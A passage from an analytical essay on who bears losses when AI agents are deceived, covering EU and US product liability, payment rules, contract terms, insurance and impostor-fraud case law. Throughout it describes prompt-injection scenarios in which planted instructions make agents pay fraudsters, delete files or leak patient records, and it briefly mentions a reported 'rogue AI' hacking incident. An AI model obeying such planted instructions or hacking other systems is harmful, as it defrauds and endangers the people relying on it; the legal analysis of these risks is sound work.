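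Several other rules make the claimant's case easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, and if it doesn't, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, a phrase that fairly describes an agent obeying the crude fake. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect when the claimant shows that one is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

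A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The test is objective, so a company can't rely on its own failure to look. A manufacturer that still controls its software also can't escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when first sold, if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. This rule would probably apply to a deployer that leaves an agent unrepaired after a new attack becomes known.

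The fraudster's involvement doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes, because the directive holds a manufacturer fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause damage. The manufacturer may recover from others afterwards. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the award. Contract terms cannot take away the victim's rights.

These rules don't cover the wholesaler's loss, although they would favor the wholesaler if they did. The directive provides compensation for only a few listed kinds of damage, and only when a natural person, meaning a human being, suffers them.

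| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A wholesaler's agent pays 40,000 dollars to a fraudster | No, because the victim is a business and has lost only money |
| A private customer's shopping agent pays a fraudster | No, because lost money alone is not a listed kind of damage |
| A planted instruction makes an agent delete a family's photographs | Yes, if the agent was defective |
| A planted instruction makes an agent turn off a home's heating and the pipes burst | Yes, if the agent was defective |
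| A planted instruction makes an agent send a patient's records to a stranger | Probably not, unless the patient suffers a medically recognised psychological injury, because copying data neither destroys nor corrupts it |

Even a self-employed wholesaler's claim would fail, because the loss did not result from injury or property damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about lost money and reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear its AI agent's losses. The directive therefore makes it easier for claimants to prove their case but does not cover the kind of loss that deceived payment agents are most likely to cause.

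National contract and negligence law still applies to those losses. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive that would have made fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The centre-right opposed new rules, and its negotiator Arba Kokalari said that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

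### Design defects in the United States

American product liability law requires claimants to prove more for a design defect than for a manufacturing defect. Courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, such as a crack in one bottle from a batch. For several decades they could apply it to defective designs as well. But *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability moved design defects to a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence.

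Under the risk-utility test, the claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and the court weighs the cost of that design against the harm it would have prevented. Most claims about deceived agents would concern design. Every customer has the same software, so a defect would not be confined to one copy, even though two runs of the same agent may treat the same message differently.

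For the redirected invoice, an obvious alternative is a product that holds every changed account number until someone phones the supplier. To succeed against the model's developer, the wholesaler would have to identify a better way to build the model. It might find one for the crude fake, but probably not for the hijacked mailbox. Negligence gives nearly the same results, and the pure economic loss rule could still defeat the claim.

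### The bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. Congress had apparently not passed it by August 2026, when Axios described the Take It Down Act, a law on intimate images, as the main AI-specific federal law.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led the Senate to take up liability again. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican, said at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI developers should face product-liability standards. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have since introduced a bill. It would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their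 models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's stance as being at odds with much of his party and the White House, so the bill's prospects are doubtful.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

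The Hawley–Murphy bill would do little for the wholesaler, because its agent did not hack anyone. The bill could matter if a planted instruction caused an agent to hack another company's systems. Trahan's draft comes closer to addressing the wholesaler's problem, which is that the wholesaler never dealt with the developer. But easier access to court would not help a fraud victim much unless the right to sue covers purely financial losses.

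### Ramakrishnan's objections

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits that suppliers create but can't charge for. Suppose each job an agent does earns its deployer 3 dollars and gives other people 2 dollars' worth of benefit for free. Even with proper care, each job causes strangers an expected loss of 4 dollars. The job is worth doing, because the benefits total 5 dollars. But a strictly liable deployer would lose a dollar on each job and stop, while a careful deployer under negligence would carry on.

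This objection is weaker when the victims are customers. A wholesaler that no longer bears 4 dollars of expected fraud per request should be willing to pay about 4 dollars more per request, so the deployer can recover the cost by raising its price. The objection is strongest for models that companies give away. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software addresses the first concern but leaves some victims with nobody to sue.

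Ramakrishnan ties the point about benefits to deliberate misuse. If a developer had to pay for every crime that someone committed with a general-purpose model, it might restrict honest uses as well. A deceived agent is a different case because the fraudster who writes to the bookkeeping agent is not the deployer's customer, and the wholesaler, who is, was using the product for its intended purpose. Paying the wrong person is a failure of the service the deployer sold, so there is a stronger reason to hold the deployer liable for it than to hold a developer liable for a criminal's use of its model.

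Strict liability can also give a company too little incentive to take precautions when it can't pay for the harm it causes. For example, a deployer with 5 million dollars in assets might face a 10% yearly chance of a mass fraud that would cost its customers 400 million. A 400,000-dollar precaution would cut the chance to 4%, reducing the expected loss by 24 million dollars. Under strict liability, the precaution would lower the deployer's expected payment only from 500,000 dollars to 200,000, so the deployer would save money by skipping it. Under negligence, the precaution would eliminate the whole 500,000 dollars, because a careful company owes nothing. Unless insurance or a capital requirement covers the shortfall, negligence gives this deployer a stronger incentive to take the precaution.

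Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection is that the threat of tort liability is likely to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that nobody yet understands well, although society depends heavily on developers to find them. He therefore wants regulation under which government bodies or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate properly.

He directs this criticism at tort liability generally, and strict liability doesn't obviously make the problem worse. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often obeys text addressed to "the AI assistant". Under negligence, the results can prove that the developer knew of the danger, although a record of careful testing can also help its defence. Under a purely strict rule, the developer would owe compensation whether or not it had known, so private testing can only help it prevent future losses. Publication is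 harder to encourage under either rule, because publishing a weakness helps victims connect their losses with the model and may also help attackers. The EU's disclosure rules let a claimant obtain existing test results, but they don't require a developer to run tests.

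## Settling losses by contract and payment rules

Under negligence, nobody knows who will pay for a fraud until a court decides who was careless, and even under strict liability people can argue for years about whether a product was defective. Companies that move money often set rules in advance for who will pay, or a regulator sets the rules for them. A bank can apply a fixed rule in days, customers can find out what they stand to lose before they give an agent their password, and an insurer can price a loss more easily when it knows who will bear it.

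By the late 1980s, businesses in the United States were sending more than a trillion dollars a day by wire, but no comprehensive body of law governed the transfers. According to the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), the drafters of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, wrote precise rules so that banks and their business customers could predict the risk and insure against it.

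### Business transfers under Article 4A

The bank ordinarily bears the loss from an unauthorised payment order. It can shift the loss to its customer by showing that the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. It can also shift the loss from a thief's order if it and the customer had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure for verifying orders and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can then shift the loss back only by proving that the thief did not gain access through the customer's own staff, systems or information.

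A judge, not a jury, decides whether the procedure was commercially reasonable. Under New York's version of the rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), the judge considers the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses a weaker one and agrees in writing to be bound by it, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable.

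In *Patco*, thieves used an employee's password and security answers to send six payments totalling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a small Maine contractor, in May 2009. The bank's software gave the first payment a risk score of 790 out of 1,000, far above Patco's usual range of 10 to 214, but nobody at the bank looked at it. The bank had also set its system to ask the security questions for every payment above $1, rather than only those above $100,000, which gave keystroke-recording malware many more chances to capture the answers. The First Circuit held that these failures, taken together, made the procedure commercially unreasonable. It sent the case back without deciding what duties Patco itself had.

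The Eighth Circuit left the whole loss with the customer in *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014). A thief infected an employee's computer at Choice, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, and sent $440,000 to Cyprus in March 2010. The bank had offered "dual control", under which a second employee must approve each payment from a separate login, but Choice signed a waiver. Four months before the theft, Choice asked the bank about this kind of fraud, and the bank recommended dual control again. Choice declined because one person was often alone in the office.

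In *Choice Escrow*, the attacker's skill raised the standard the bank had to meet. The bank's own expert acknowledged that by 2010 thieves had software that could imitate a customer's computer, so passwords and device recognition alone may no longer have been enough. The bank met the standard because it had responded to the new attacks by offering dual control. Article 4A can require more of banks as attacks improve, because the court examines whether the security procedure suits the attacks that banks know about, whereas a reasonable-agent benchmark that compares failure rates would require less.

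Dual control might not remain effective if AI agents replace the employees who propose and approve payments. The Eighth Circuit reasoned that about one recipient in every few thousand falls for a malicious email, so two people at one company are very unlikely to fall for the same one. If the rate is one in 3,000 and employees' mistakes are independent, the chance that two particular employees are both fooled is about one in nine million. A wholesaler that had one agent propose payments and a second copy of the same model approve them would get much less protection, because a message that fools the first copy may well fool the second.

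Article 4A hasn't kept these disputes out of court, either. Patco waited three years for an appeal ruling that settled only part of its case, and Choice waited four years for its ruling. Article 4A's "commercially reasonable" test brings back some of the argument that fixed rules are supposed to avoid. That argument is still narrower than the one in a negligence trial, because it concerns a procedure that existed before the theft.

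### Consumer transfers under Regulation E

American consumers' electronic transfers fall under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 rather than Article 4A. The Act and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation E, limit what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers from a bank account. Under the eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (2026), a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it loses at most 50 dollars, and one who takes longer generally loses at most 500. But a consumer who does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank statement showing it must bear later losses that a prompt report would have prevented. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that banks can't use their contracts to increase the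 consumer's share.

These limits apply only to "unauthorized" transfers. Under the definition quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers*, someone other than the consumer must have initiated the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* (2016), gives the example of a co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer granted, in which case the consumer is fully liable. However, the transfer is unauthorized if someone obtained the access device from the consumer by fraud.

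Suppose a household gives an agent its bank login to pay bills, and a planted instruction makes the agent pay a stranger. A court could treat the agent as a tool, so that the household made the payment and the limits don't apply. It could treat the agent like the co-worker, with the same result. Or it could decide that the stranger initiated the transfer after gaining the use of the login by fraud, which would leave the bank with nearly all the loss. This last reading fits a planted instruction better than a false bill, because a stranger whose instructions the agent obeys is more or less operating it, whereas an agent that pays a false bill is still trying to pay the household's bills, even though it has been deceived.

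Commentators disagree about how the law will apply to transfers made by AI agents. Mondaq's *Authorizing agentic payments* reads the rule as presuming that an agent's transfers are authorised once the consumer hands over their credentials, even if the agent does something the consumer never intended. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that agents could dramatically increase what banks owe. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from an American banking trade group, calls the legal position unclear at best and specifically raises the case of a compromised agent. The uncertainty may help the consumer in a close dispute, because the bank must prove that a transfer was authorised. Chargeflow (2026) reports that regulators had not applied the test to AI agents as of November 2026.

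Paying by card may be somewhat safer. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that the major card networks have voluntarily promised that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised transactions, but that promise also depends on what counts as "unauthorised". The association also warns that agents seeking lower fees may route payments over newer networks, such as those that carry digital currencies, where the consumer might have no comparable protection.

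### Reimbursement in the United Kingdom

British rules protect people who are deceived into authorising a payment. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) describes the scheme, which began on 7 October 2024. (An authorised push payment, or APP, is an ordinary bank transfer.) The victim's payment firm must refund the money, normally within five business days, and the firm that received it must contribute half. The maximum refund is £85,000, and the victim's firm may deduct up to £100. The victim's firm can refuse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, although the negligence exception does not apply to vulnerable customers.

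The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses (microenterprises). It excludes international payments and money that reaches the fraudster through a cryptocurrency exchange. For covered payments, victims receive the same refund whether the lie was crude or sophisticated, unless they were grossly negligent.

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the scheme's first 18 months, firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and reimbursed 88% of the money, or £316 million. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) gives a lower reimbursement rate of 65%, up from 54% before the scheme. The 65% is a share of all confirmed scam losses, including many that the scheme doesn't cover, while the regulator's figure excludes claims that firms judged ineligible.

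Frontier's evaluation also found that the value of scams over the main payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, while payment firms' costs rose by £44 million to £56 million a year. It found no evidence that the guaranteed refund had made consumers less cautious. This is only mildly reassuring, because a survey found that just 24% of consumers knew the scheme existed, and the rest could not have become careless because of it. Businesses that deploy payment agents would be more likely to read the rules, so the finding may not apply to them.

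The evidence that the rule made payment firms more careful is better. Firms that receive stolen money had a new reason to act once they owed half the refund. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by between 52% and 94%. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, since firms with unusually bad figures in one period tend to improve in the next, and Frontier had no comparison group because the scheme reached every firm at once. But firms said in interviews that the scheme had prompted or sped up many of their new controls.

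Fraudsters may have moved to payments outside the scheme. Losses from international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Frontier attributes some of this growth to other causes. Still, anyone who sends false bank details to an agent can choose a foreign account number, and fraudsters can learn from a fixed rule which payments nobody has to refund.

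The scheme was also written for human payers. It requires that the consumer "has been deceived" into authorising the payment, but when a fraudster deceives an agent, the consumer may never have seen the payment. The law firm Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will probably need to be extended to cover manipulated agents, including those manipulated through prompt injection. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government consulted in July 2026 on whether the rules on consent and on liability for unauthorised payments need to change for agents. The Payment Systems Regulator planned a December 2026 consultation on reimbursement, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

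### Terms of service

These payment rules divide losses between customers and payment firms, and do not themselves require the agent's developer or deployer to pay anything. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, but it can't retrain a model or add a check to another company's bookkeeping product. Whether the companies that could do those things bear any of the loss depends heavily on their contracts.

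According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, businesses that deploy agents can ask the vendor for an indemnity (a promise to cover losses from unauthorised conduct or malfunctions), while vendors can disclaim liability, limit damages and pass compliance duties to the deployer. Vendors will probably also make human oversight a condition of the contract. If a bookkeeping product's terms require a person to approve each payment and the wholesaler has turned approvals off, the vendor can answer a claim by saying that the wholesaler broke the contract.

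*Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), by Variant, an investment firm that funds such developers, recommends capping damages, disclaiming warranties and making users accept a list of foreseeable risks. Its main example is *Singh v. Illusory Systems*, a class action over a $186 million hack of the Nomad Bridge, a cryptocurrency service. Singh sued the developer for negligence. The court dismissed that claim under the economic loss doctrine, holding that the terms of use governed the dispute. In those terms, Singh had accepted the service at his "sole risk" and given up any claim over hacks by third parties.

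A damages cap can also remove the incentive to take a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the wholesaler pays 100 dollars a month for its bookkeeping agent, and the terms cap damages at a year's fees. After a 40,000-dollar fraud, it can recover only 1,200 dollars, or 3%. On the earlier invented figures, a 15-dollar telephone call prevents 36 dollars of expected loss per request. Under the cap, the deployer bears only 3% of that loss, about 1.08 dollars, so it has no financial reason to pay for the call except the risk of losing customers.

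A large company with lawyers may prefer a cheap product with a low liability cap and buy insurance, as defenders of such terms can argue. People at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium on agent payments doubted that consumers could get significant protection by contract, since they have little bargaining power and rarely read the terms. They also doubted that many consumers would bring small claims, partly because arbitration clauses restrict class actions. A small wholesaler that clicks "accept" isn't in a much stronger position. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear its AI agent's losses, which suggests that a big provider need not offer generous terms.

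Terms also bind only the people who agree to them. As Frankfurt Kurnit notes, an allocation between a business and its vendor does not bind consumers or regulators. Someone whose bank details leak from a stranger's mailbox never agreed to any terms. Even users may not have agreed, because, as Variant points out, an agent inside another company's app may have no screen on which to show its terms and get consent. Bankrbot, which took payment orders from posts on X, worked in that kind of setting.

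### Records of authority and insurance

Card networks and technology companies are building their own systems for agent payments. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks, with competing methods for authenticating an agent and verifying what its user wanted. Chargeflow advises merchants to keep a signed record of the customer's consent for every order an agent places. Pinsent Masons describes a possible digital token that the user would create and the agent would present with each payment. The token would be valid only for a limited time and purpose.

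A token's protection against deception depends on what it limits. One that allows "payments to this supplier, up to 50,000 dollars, until December" would not have stopped payment of the redirected invoice, because the agent believed it was paying that supplier. Worse, the token would be evidence that the wholesaler had authorised the payment. A token tied to the supplier's existing account number would have blocked the payment in all three versions of the fraud, as long as the agent could not issue itself a new token.

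These systems have done less to determine who pays. The payment processor Worldpay, in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, says that how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms divide liability remains largely unresolved for disputes beyond straightforward fraud. The Consumer Bankers Association, whose members have an obvious interest in sharing the losses, suggests private network rules that would apply to developers as well as banks and merchants. Such rules could cover the companies that build the agents, which the payment regimes leave out.

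In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two start-ups made a more detailed proposal, the Agentic Risk Standard, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* An independent account would hold the agent provider's fee until someone had verified the work. A provider whose agent handles customers' money would first post collateral, and an underwriter could charge a premium and promise to reimburse the customer if the agent failed. The contract would still have to define failure. An agent that obeys a crude fake message has plainly failed, but an underwriter might argue that an agent deceived by a fraudulent message from a supplier's real mailbox worked as designed.

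The researchers expect pricing to be the bottleneck, and deception is especially hard to price because copies of one agent tend to fail together. Suppose an insurer covers the 10,000 firms in the earlier example, and a criminal sends them all the same untested message. The average bill is 8 million dollars whether clerks or identical agents read it. If the clerks err independently, the insurer will usually receive between 170 and 230 claims. With the agents, it has a one-in-fifty chance of owing 400 million dollars and otherwise pays nothing. The insurer could cover the clerks from ordinary premiums, but to cover the agents it would need very large reserves, a low limit on total payouts or an exclusion for attacks that hit many customers at once. A clear rule about who pays makes losses easier to insure but doesn't remove the risk that many agents fail together.

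### The redirected invoice under fixed rules

Under the payment rules, liability for a loss depends much more on who the victim is and how the money was sent than on how convincing the message was.

| Who loses the money | Probable result |
|---|---|
| An American wholesaler | The wholesaler bears the loss as against its bank |
| An American household whose agent pays a false bill from its bank account | Unclear: the household may bear only a small capped amount or the whole loss |
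| A British microenterprise whose owner approved the payment | A refund, less up to £100, unless the owner was grossly negligent |
| A British microenterprise whose agent paid without approval | Unclear, because the fraudster deceived only the agent |
| A larger British wholesaler | No right to a refund under the scheme |
| Any British victim whose money went to a foreign account | No right to a refund under the scheme |

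The American wholesaler fares badly because Article 4A is about whether an order really came from the customer, and this one did. The wholesaler permitted the agent to pay invoices, and the agent used the wholesaler's login, so the bank can argue that the wholesaler authorised the payment. If a court disagreed because software cannot be an agent in law, the bank could still rely on having followed a reasonable security procedure. *Patco* would help the wholesaler only if the order was unauthorised and the bank's procedure was poor.

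Whether the British microenterprise gets a refund may depend on whether a person glanced at the screen and clicked "approve", even if the click did nothing to detect the fraud. That is a strange reason to keep a human involved, and a good argument for deciding explicitly whether deceiving a customer's agent counts as deceiving the customer.

An American wholesaler that can't recover its loss from its bank must turn to the payment agent's deployer, whose terms may limit recovery to 1,200 dollars. Legislators could instead apply the structure of Article 4A to deployers. The deployer would bear the loss from a deceived agent unless it had offered a commercially reasonable way to confirm changed bank details and had followed the procedure the customer chose. A wholesaler that refused confirmation by telephone in writing, after a clear explanation of the risk, would bear the 40,000 dollar loss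 itself, as Choice Escrow bore its own. If the deployer had never offered the call, it would pay whether the attacker used a crude fake, an imitated thread or a hijacked mailbox, and it could not use its terms of service to avoid this.

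## Does the attacker's skill or crime excuse the others?

If the wholesaler sues the deployer over the redirected invoice, the deployer will probably blame the fraudster. It can argue that it wasn't careless, because the deception was too good for reasonable care to catch. It can also argue that the fraudster's crime was the real cause of the loss, even if the deployer was careless. The attacker's skill matters a great deal to the argument about care but much less to the argument about cause, because a crude fraud is also a crime.

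Courts have had little chance to consider either argument in cases involving AI agents, but they have often decided who pays when an impostor fools a person.

### Businesses that paid the wrong account

The closest precedent to the redirected invoice is *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a federal appeal decision in which the Sixth Circuit applied Ohio law. Don Hinds, a car dealer in Indiana, agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend, a dealer in Ohio, for about $736,225. A hacker had got into the email account of Beau Townsend's sales manager and set up rules that hid the buyer's messages from him and sent copies to the hacker, who passed on only the harmless ones. When the buyer proposed to pay by cheque, as was usual between the two dealers, the hacker replied from the manager's real address that "tax related procedures" made a wire transfer preferable.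 The buyer wired the money to a Texas account in the name of K.B. Key Logistics and collected the cars.

In one case, a hacker used a seller's email account to trick a person, rather than an AI agent, into wiring payment to the wrong place. The trial judge found both companies careless, the seller about its email security and the buyer about checking who had requested the transfer, but ordered the buyer to pay the full price again because the seller had never received it. The appeal court reversed this and ordered a trial to decide which company had been best placed to prevent the fraud and how far each was responsible. It did not treat the hacker's skill as an excuse for either company. There was also evidence that an alert reader could have stopped the fraud: another dealer received false wiring instructions from the same account, grew suspicious and contacted the seller.

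The court drew on two earlier trial decisions. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), fraudsters hacked both sides' email accounts, created near-identical addresses and diverted $570,000. The judge called them "sophisticated" and found neither side negligent in how it had looked after its email. Despite the fraudsters' skill, the buyer still bore the loss, because the new bank details conflicted with the old ones and should have prompted it to check with the seller.

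In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), the person owed a $63,000 settlement lost the case. Bile's lawyer learned that someone had tried to divert the money to a London bank account, but he did not warn the law firm that was about to pay it. Two days later the firm received a request to use that account, sent from the lawyer's email address and written in his usual style. The firm paid, evidently without telephoning him. The judge found that it had used ordinary care and did not have to pay again. The convincing message helped the firm's case, but so did the lawyer's failure to warn it about a fraud he knew someone was attempting.

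The Sixth Circuit's more recent decision in *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025) is harsher on the payer. Smyrna mailed two cheques totalling $267,658.50 to Florida after a fraudster posed as Schultz, its business partner. The first email appeared to come from Schultz's real address, and a later one came from an address with an extra letter "i". The trial judge gave no weight to this difference. The judge called phoning Schultz about a new payee in a new state "a very, very simple fix", and Smyrna bore the whole loss because nobody there had done so.

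Schultz had also been careless, running its business email through a Yahoo account with shared passwords. But nobody could prove whose system the fraudster had entered, so the judge could not find that Schultz's poor security had contributed to the loss. The appeal court decided only that the judge had made no clear error, so another judge might divide a similar loss differently on better evidence.

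This reasoning carries over to AI agents fairly easily, because the wholesaler, like the buyers in those disputes, would be arguing over whether it still owed its supplier. If the fraudster wrote from the supplier's hijacked mailbox, the wholesaler could argue that the supplier should lose some of the 40,000 dollars because its security was weak. The supplier would answer that the wholesaler had let software change an account number without a telephone call. Under the reasoning in *Schultz*, the wholesaler might well bear the whole loss.

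The cases help less in a claim against the deployer or developer. They were contract disputes between trading partners, so the rule against recovering pure economic loss in negligence did not bar recovery. They don't create a duty for a software company that never dealt with the payer. Both appeal decisions are unpublished, which limits their weight as precedents. In such a claim, the cases are mainly useful as evidence of what judges expect from anyone who changes a supplier's payment details.

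In *Beau Townsend*, the Sixth Circuit also discussed *Luken v. Buckeye Parking Corporation* (1945). A company had closed its car park for the day with a log across the entrance. A seventeen-year-old boy posed as the attendant, took a regular customer's keys and crashed her car. An Ohio court held that the company could be liable for failing to secure the site if the customer had relied on the boy in good faith and with reasonable care. By analogy, if a firm carelessly let a stranger take over its purchasing agent, a seller who reasonably believed the agent's order might hold the firm to it. However, later Ohio decisions have sometimes required more than carelessness, and the Sixth Circuit was unsure whether *Luken* still governed commercial cases.

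### Careful solicitors who still had to pay

A defendant can still owe the money even if it wins the argument about the attacker's skill. In *Dreamvar v Mishcon de Reya* (2018), the property developer Dreamvar paid £1.1 million for a London mews house to someone impersonating the owner. New Law Journal's *Fake house sale alert* reports that neither side's solicitors ever met the impostor, who took forged identity documents to a third firm for certification.

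According to Radcliffe Chambers' *Dreamvar* (2018), the trial court found that Dreamvar's solicitors, Mishcon de Reya, had acted reasonably and were not negligent. But Mishcon held the purchase money on trust and could release it only for a genuine sale. There was no genuine sale, so releasing the money was a breach of trust, however careful Mishcon had been.

English judges can excuse a trustee who acted honestly and reasonably and "ought fairly to be excused". The trial judge refused to excuse Mishcon because it had insurance and was "far better able to meet or absorb" the loss than its client (Kingsley Napley, 2018). The Court of Appeal upheld the result and also made the seller's solicitors, who had failed to verify their client's identity properly, liable for the entire price. A summary on Mondaq suggests that Mishcon should be able to recover a contribution from them, possibly the full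 amount, because they were best placed to identify the fraud.

The quality of the impersonation therefore mattered only as evidence that Mishcon had acted reasonably, which wasn't enough to excuse it. In a companion case about a different house, the buyer's negligence claim against the estate agents failed. Blaker and de Beneducci (2018) note that estate agents are not liable in negligence to an innocent buyer even if the agents made no identity checks. Mishcon had to pay despite its care because of trust law.

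*Dreamvar* would not help the wholesaler, because a bookkeeping product that sends instructions to the wholesaler's bank does not hold the money on trust. The case would matter to a law firm that let an AI agent release clients' purchase money. If an impostor deceived that agent, the firm would be in breach of trust however good the forgery was, and comparing the agent with others could help the firm only when it asked to be excused.

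### The customer who insisted on paying

In 2018 a fraudster posing as an official of Britain's financial regulator persuaded Fiona Philipp and her husband to move their savings to "safe accounts". She went to a Barclays branch twice and sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. The fraudster was skilled enough to make calls appear to come from the National Crime Agency and from a real police officer's mobile phone. When that officer visited to warn the couple, they refused to cooperate with her. Barclays phoned Mrs Philipp before each payment, and each time she confirmed it. A confirmation call does little good if it goes to the person the fraudster has already deceived, so in the case of the redirected invoice, the useful call is to the supplier.

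In the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), Lord Leggatt noted that the fraud was sophisticated but treated nearly all the details as immaterial. A bank must carry out a clear instruction from its customer, and Barclays had no duty to protect Mrs Philipp from her own decision. Her lawyers relied on cases that require a bank to make inquiries when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is defrauding the customer. Lord Leggatt said those cases rest on the limits of the agent's authority, since nobody authorises an agent to steal from them. Mrs Philipp had given the instructions herself, and a person who is deceived into giving an instruction still intends to give it.

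A deployer could not easily rely on this decision. Lord Leggatt pointed out that a duty of care applies only so far as a contract leaves some latitude in how to do the work. A bookkeeping agent has a good deal of latitude, because customers buy it to match invoices to orders and keep payment details correct. A bank has very little when a customer tells it to send a sum to a particular account, so the wholesaler's bank could rely on *Philipp* much more easily than the deployer could.

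In the part of the judgment about agents, Lord Leggatt held that someone who deals with an agent cannot rely on apparent authority after failing to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made. In *Apparent authority post Philipp v Barclays* (2024), Clyde & Co expects this test to affect commercial dealings well beyond banking. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, but a court might reason by analogy if one sent a payment order to a bank. The difference between a planted goal and a false fact would then matter again, because an AI agent obeying a planted instruction to pay a stranger resembles a dishonest employee, while one paying a false invoice resembles Mrs Philipp. The bank might therefore have to check with the customer if it had good reason to suspect that the agent had been hijacked, but it would not have to check an order to pay the false invoice.

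If a court accepted that analogy, the customer would also have less to prove than in negligence. Fountain Court Chambers' *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026) describes how *Philipp* made the older cases depend on whether the customer had authorised the payment. A bank that ignores warning signs and makes an unauthorised payment can't debit the account. As Lord Leggatt observed, the customer doesn't have to show that an inquiry would have exposed the fraud, which a negligence claimant would have to prove.

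One of Lord Leggatt's side remarks fits AI agents better than the main ruling does. He cited *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), in which an Australian judge imagined a paymaster told by his employer to take the staff's wages to the pay office. If the paymaster learns on the way that armed robbers have occupied the office, it would be unreasonable to deliver the money. Lord Leggatt left open whether banks should follow such a rule, but stressed that it concerns an agent who knows something the principal does not. A bookkeeping agent is often in that position. It has processed the email that changed the supplier's account number, and the wholesaler has never seen that email. If courts applied the same idea to AI products, a reasonable product would report the change before paying, however genuine the email looked.

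### A successful hack and the burden of proof

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *VB/Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) that a successful attack does not by itself prove poor security, though hindsight can tempt judges to treat it as proof. Hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's revenue agency and published personal data about millions of people, one of whom sued for compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

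As *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024) explains, the court held that a breach does not by itself show that an organisation's security measures were inappropriate. But the data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data) must prove that they were appropriate. The hackers' involvement would release the revenue agency from liability only if the agency proved that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

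When the evidence is too thin to establish what happened, the burden of proof decides the case. In *Schultz*, nobody could show how the fraudster got in, so poor email security did not count against Schultz. Under the GDPR, the same gap in the evidence would count against the organisation with the poor security. If an outsider tricked a clinic's AI agent into sending out a patient's records, the clinic would have to prove that its controls were adequate. It could cite the attacker's skill as part of its proof, for instance by showing that the attack had defeated several well-designed defences, but it would probably fail if it had kept no logs of what the agent read.

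This precedent applies directly to deceived agents because it concerns the security of personal data, whatever kind of system holds it. The GDPR also allows compensation for distress without a recognised psychological injury, a loss that the EU's product liability directive mostly leaves out. But the precedent doesn't cover the wholesaler's 40,000 dollars, and it often won't apply to the model's developer, because the business that runs the mailbox usually decides how to use the data in it.

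### When a crime relieves a careless party

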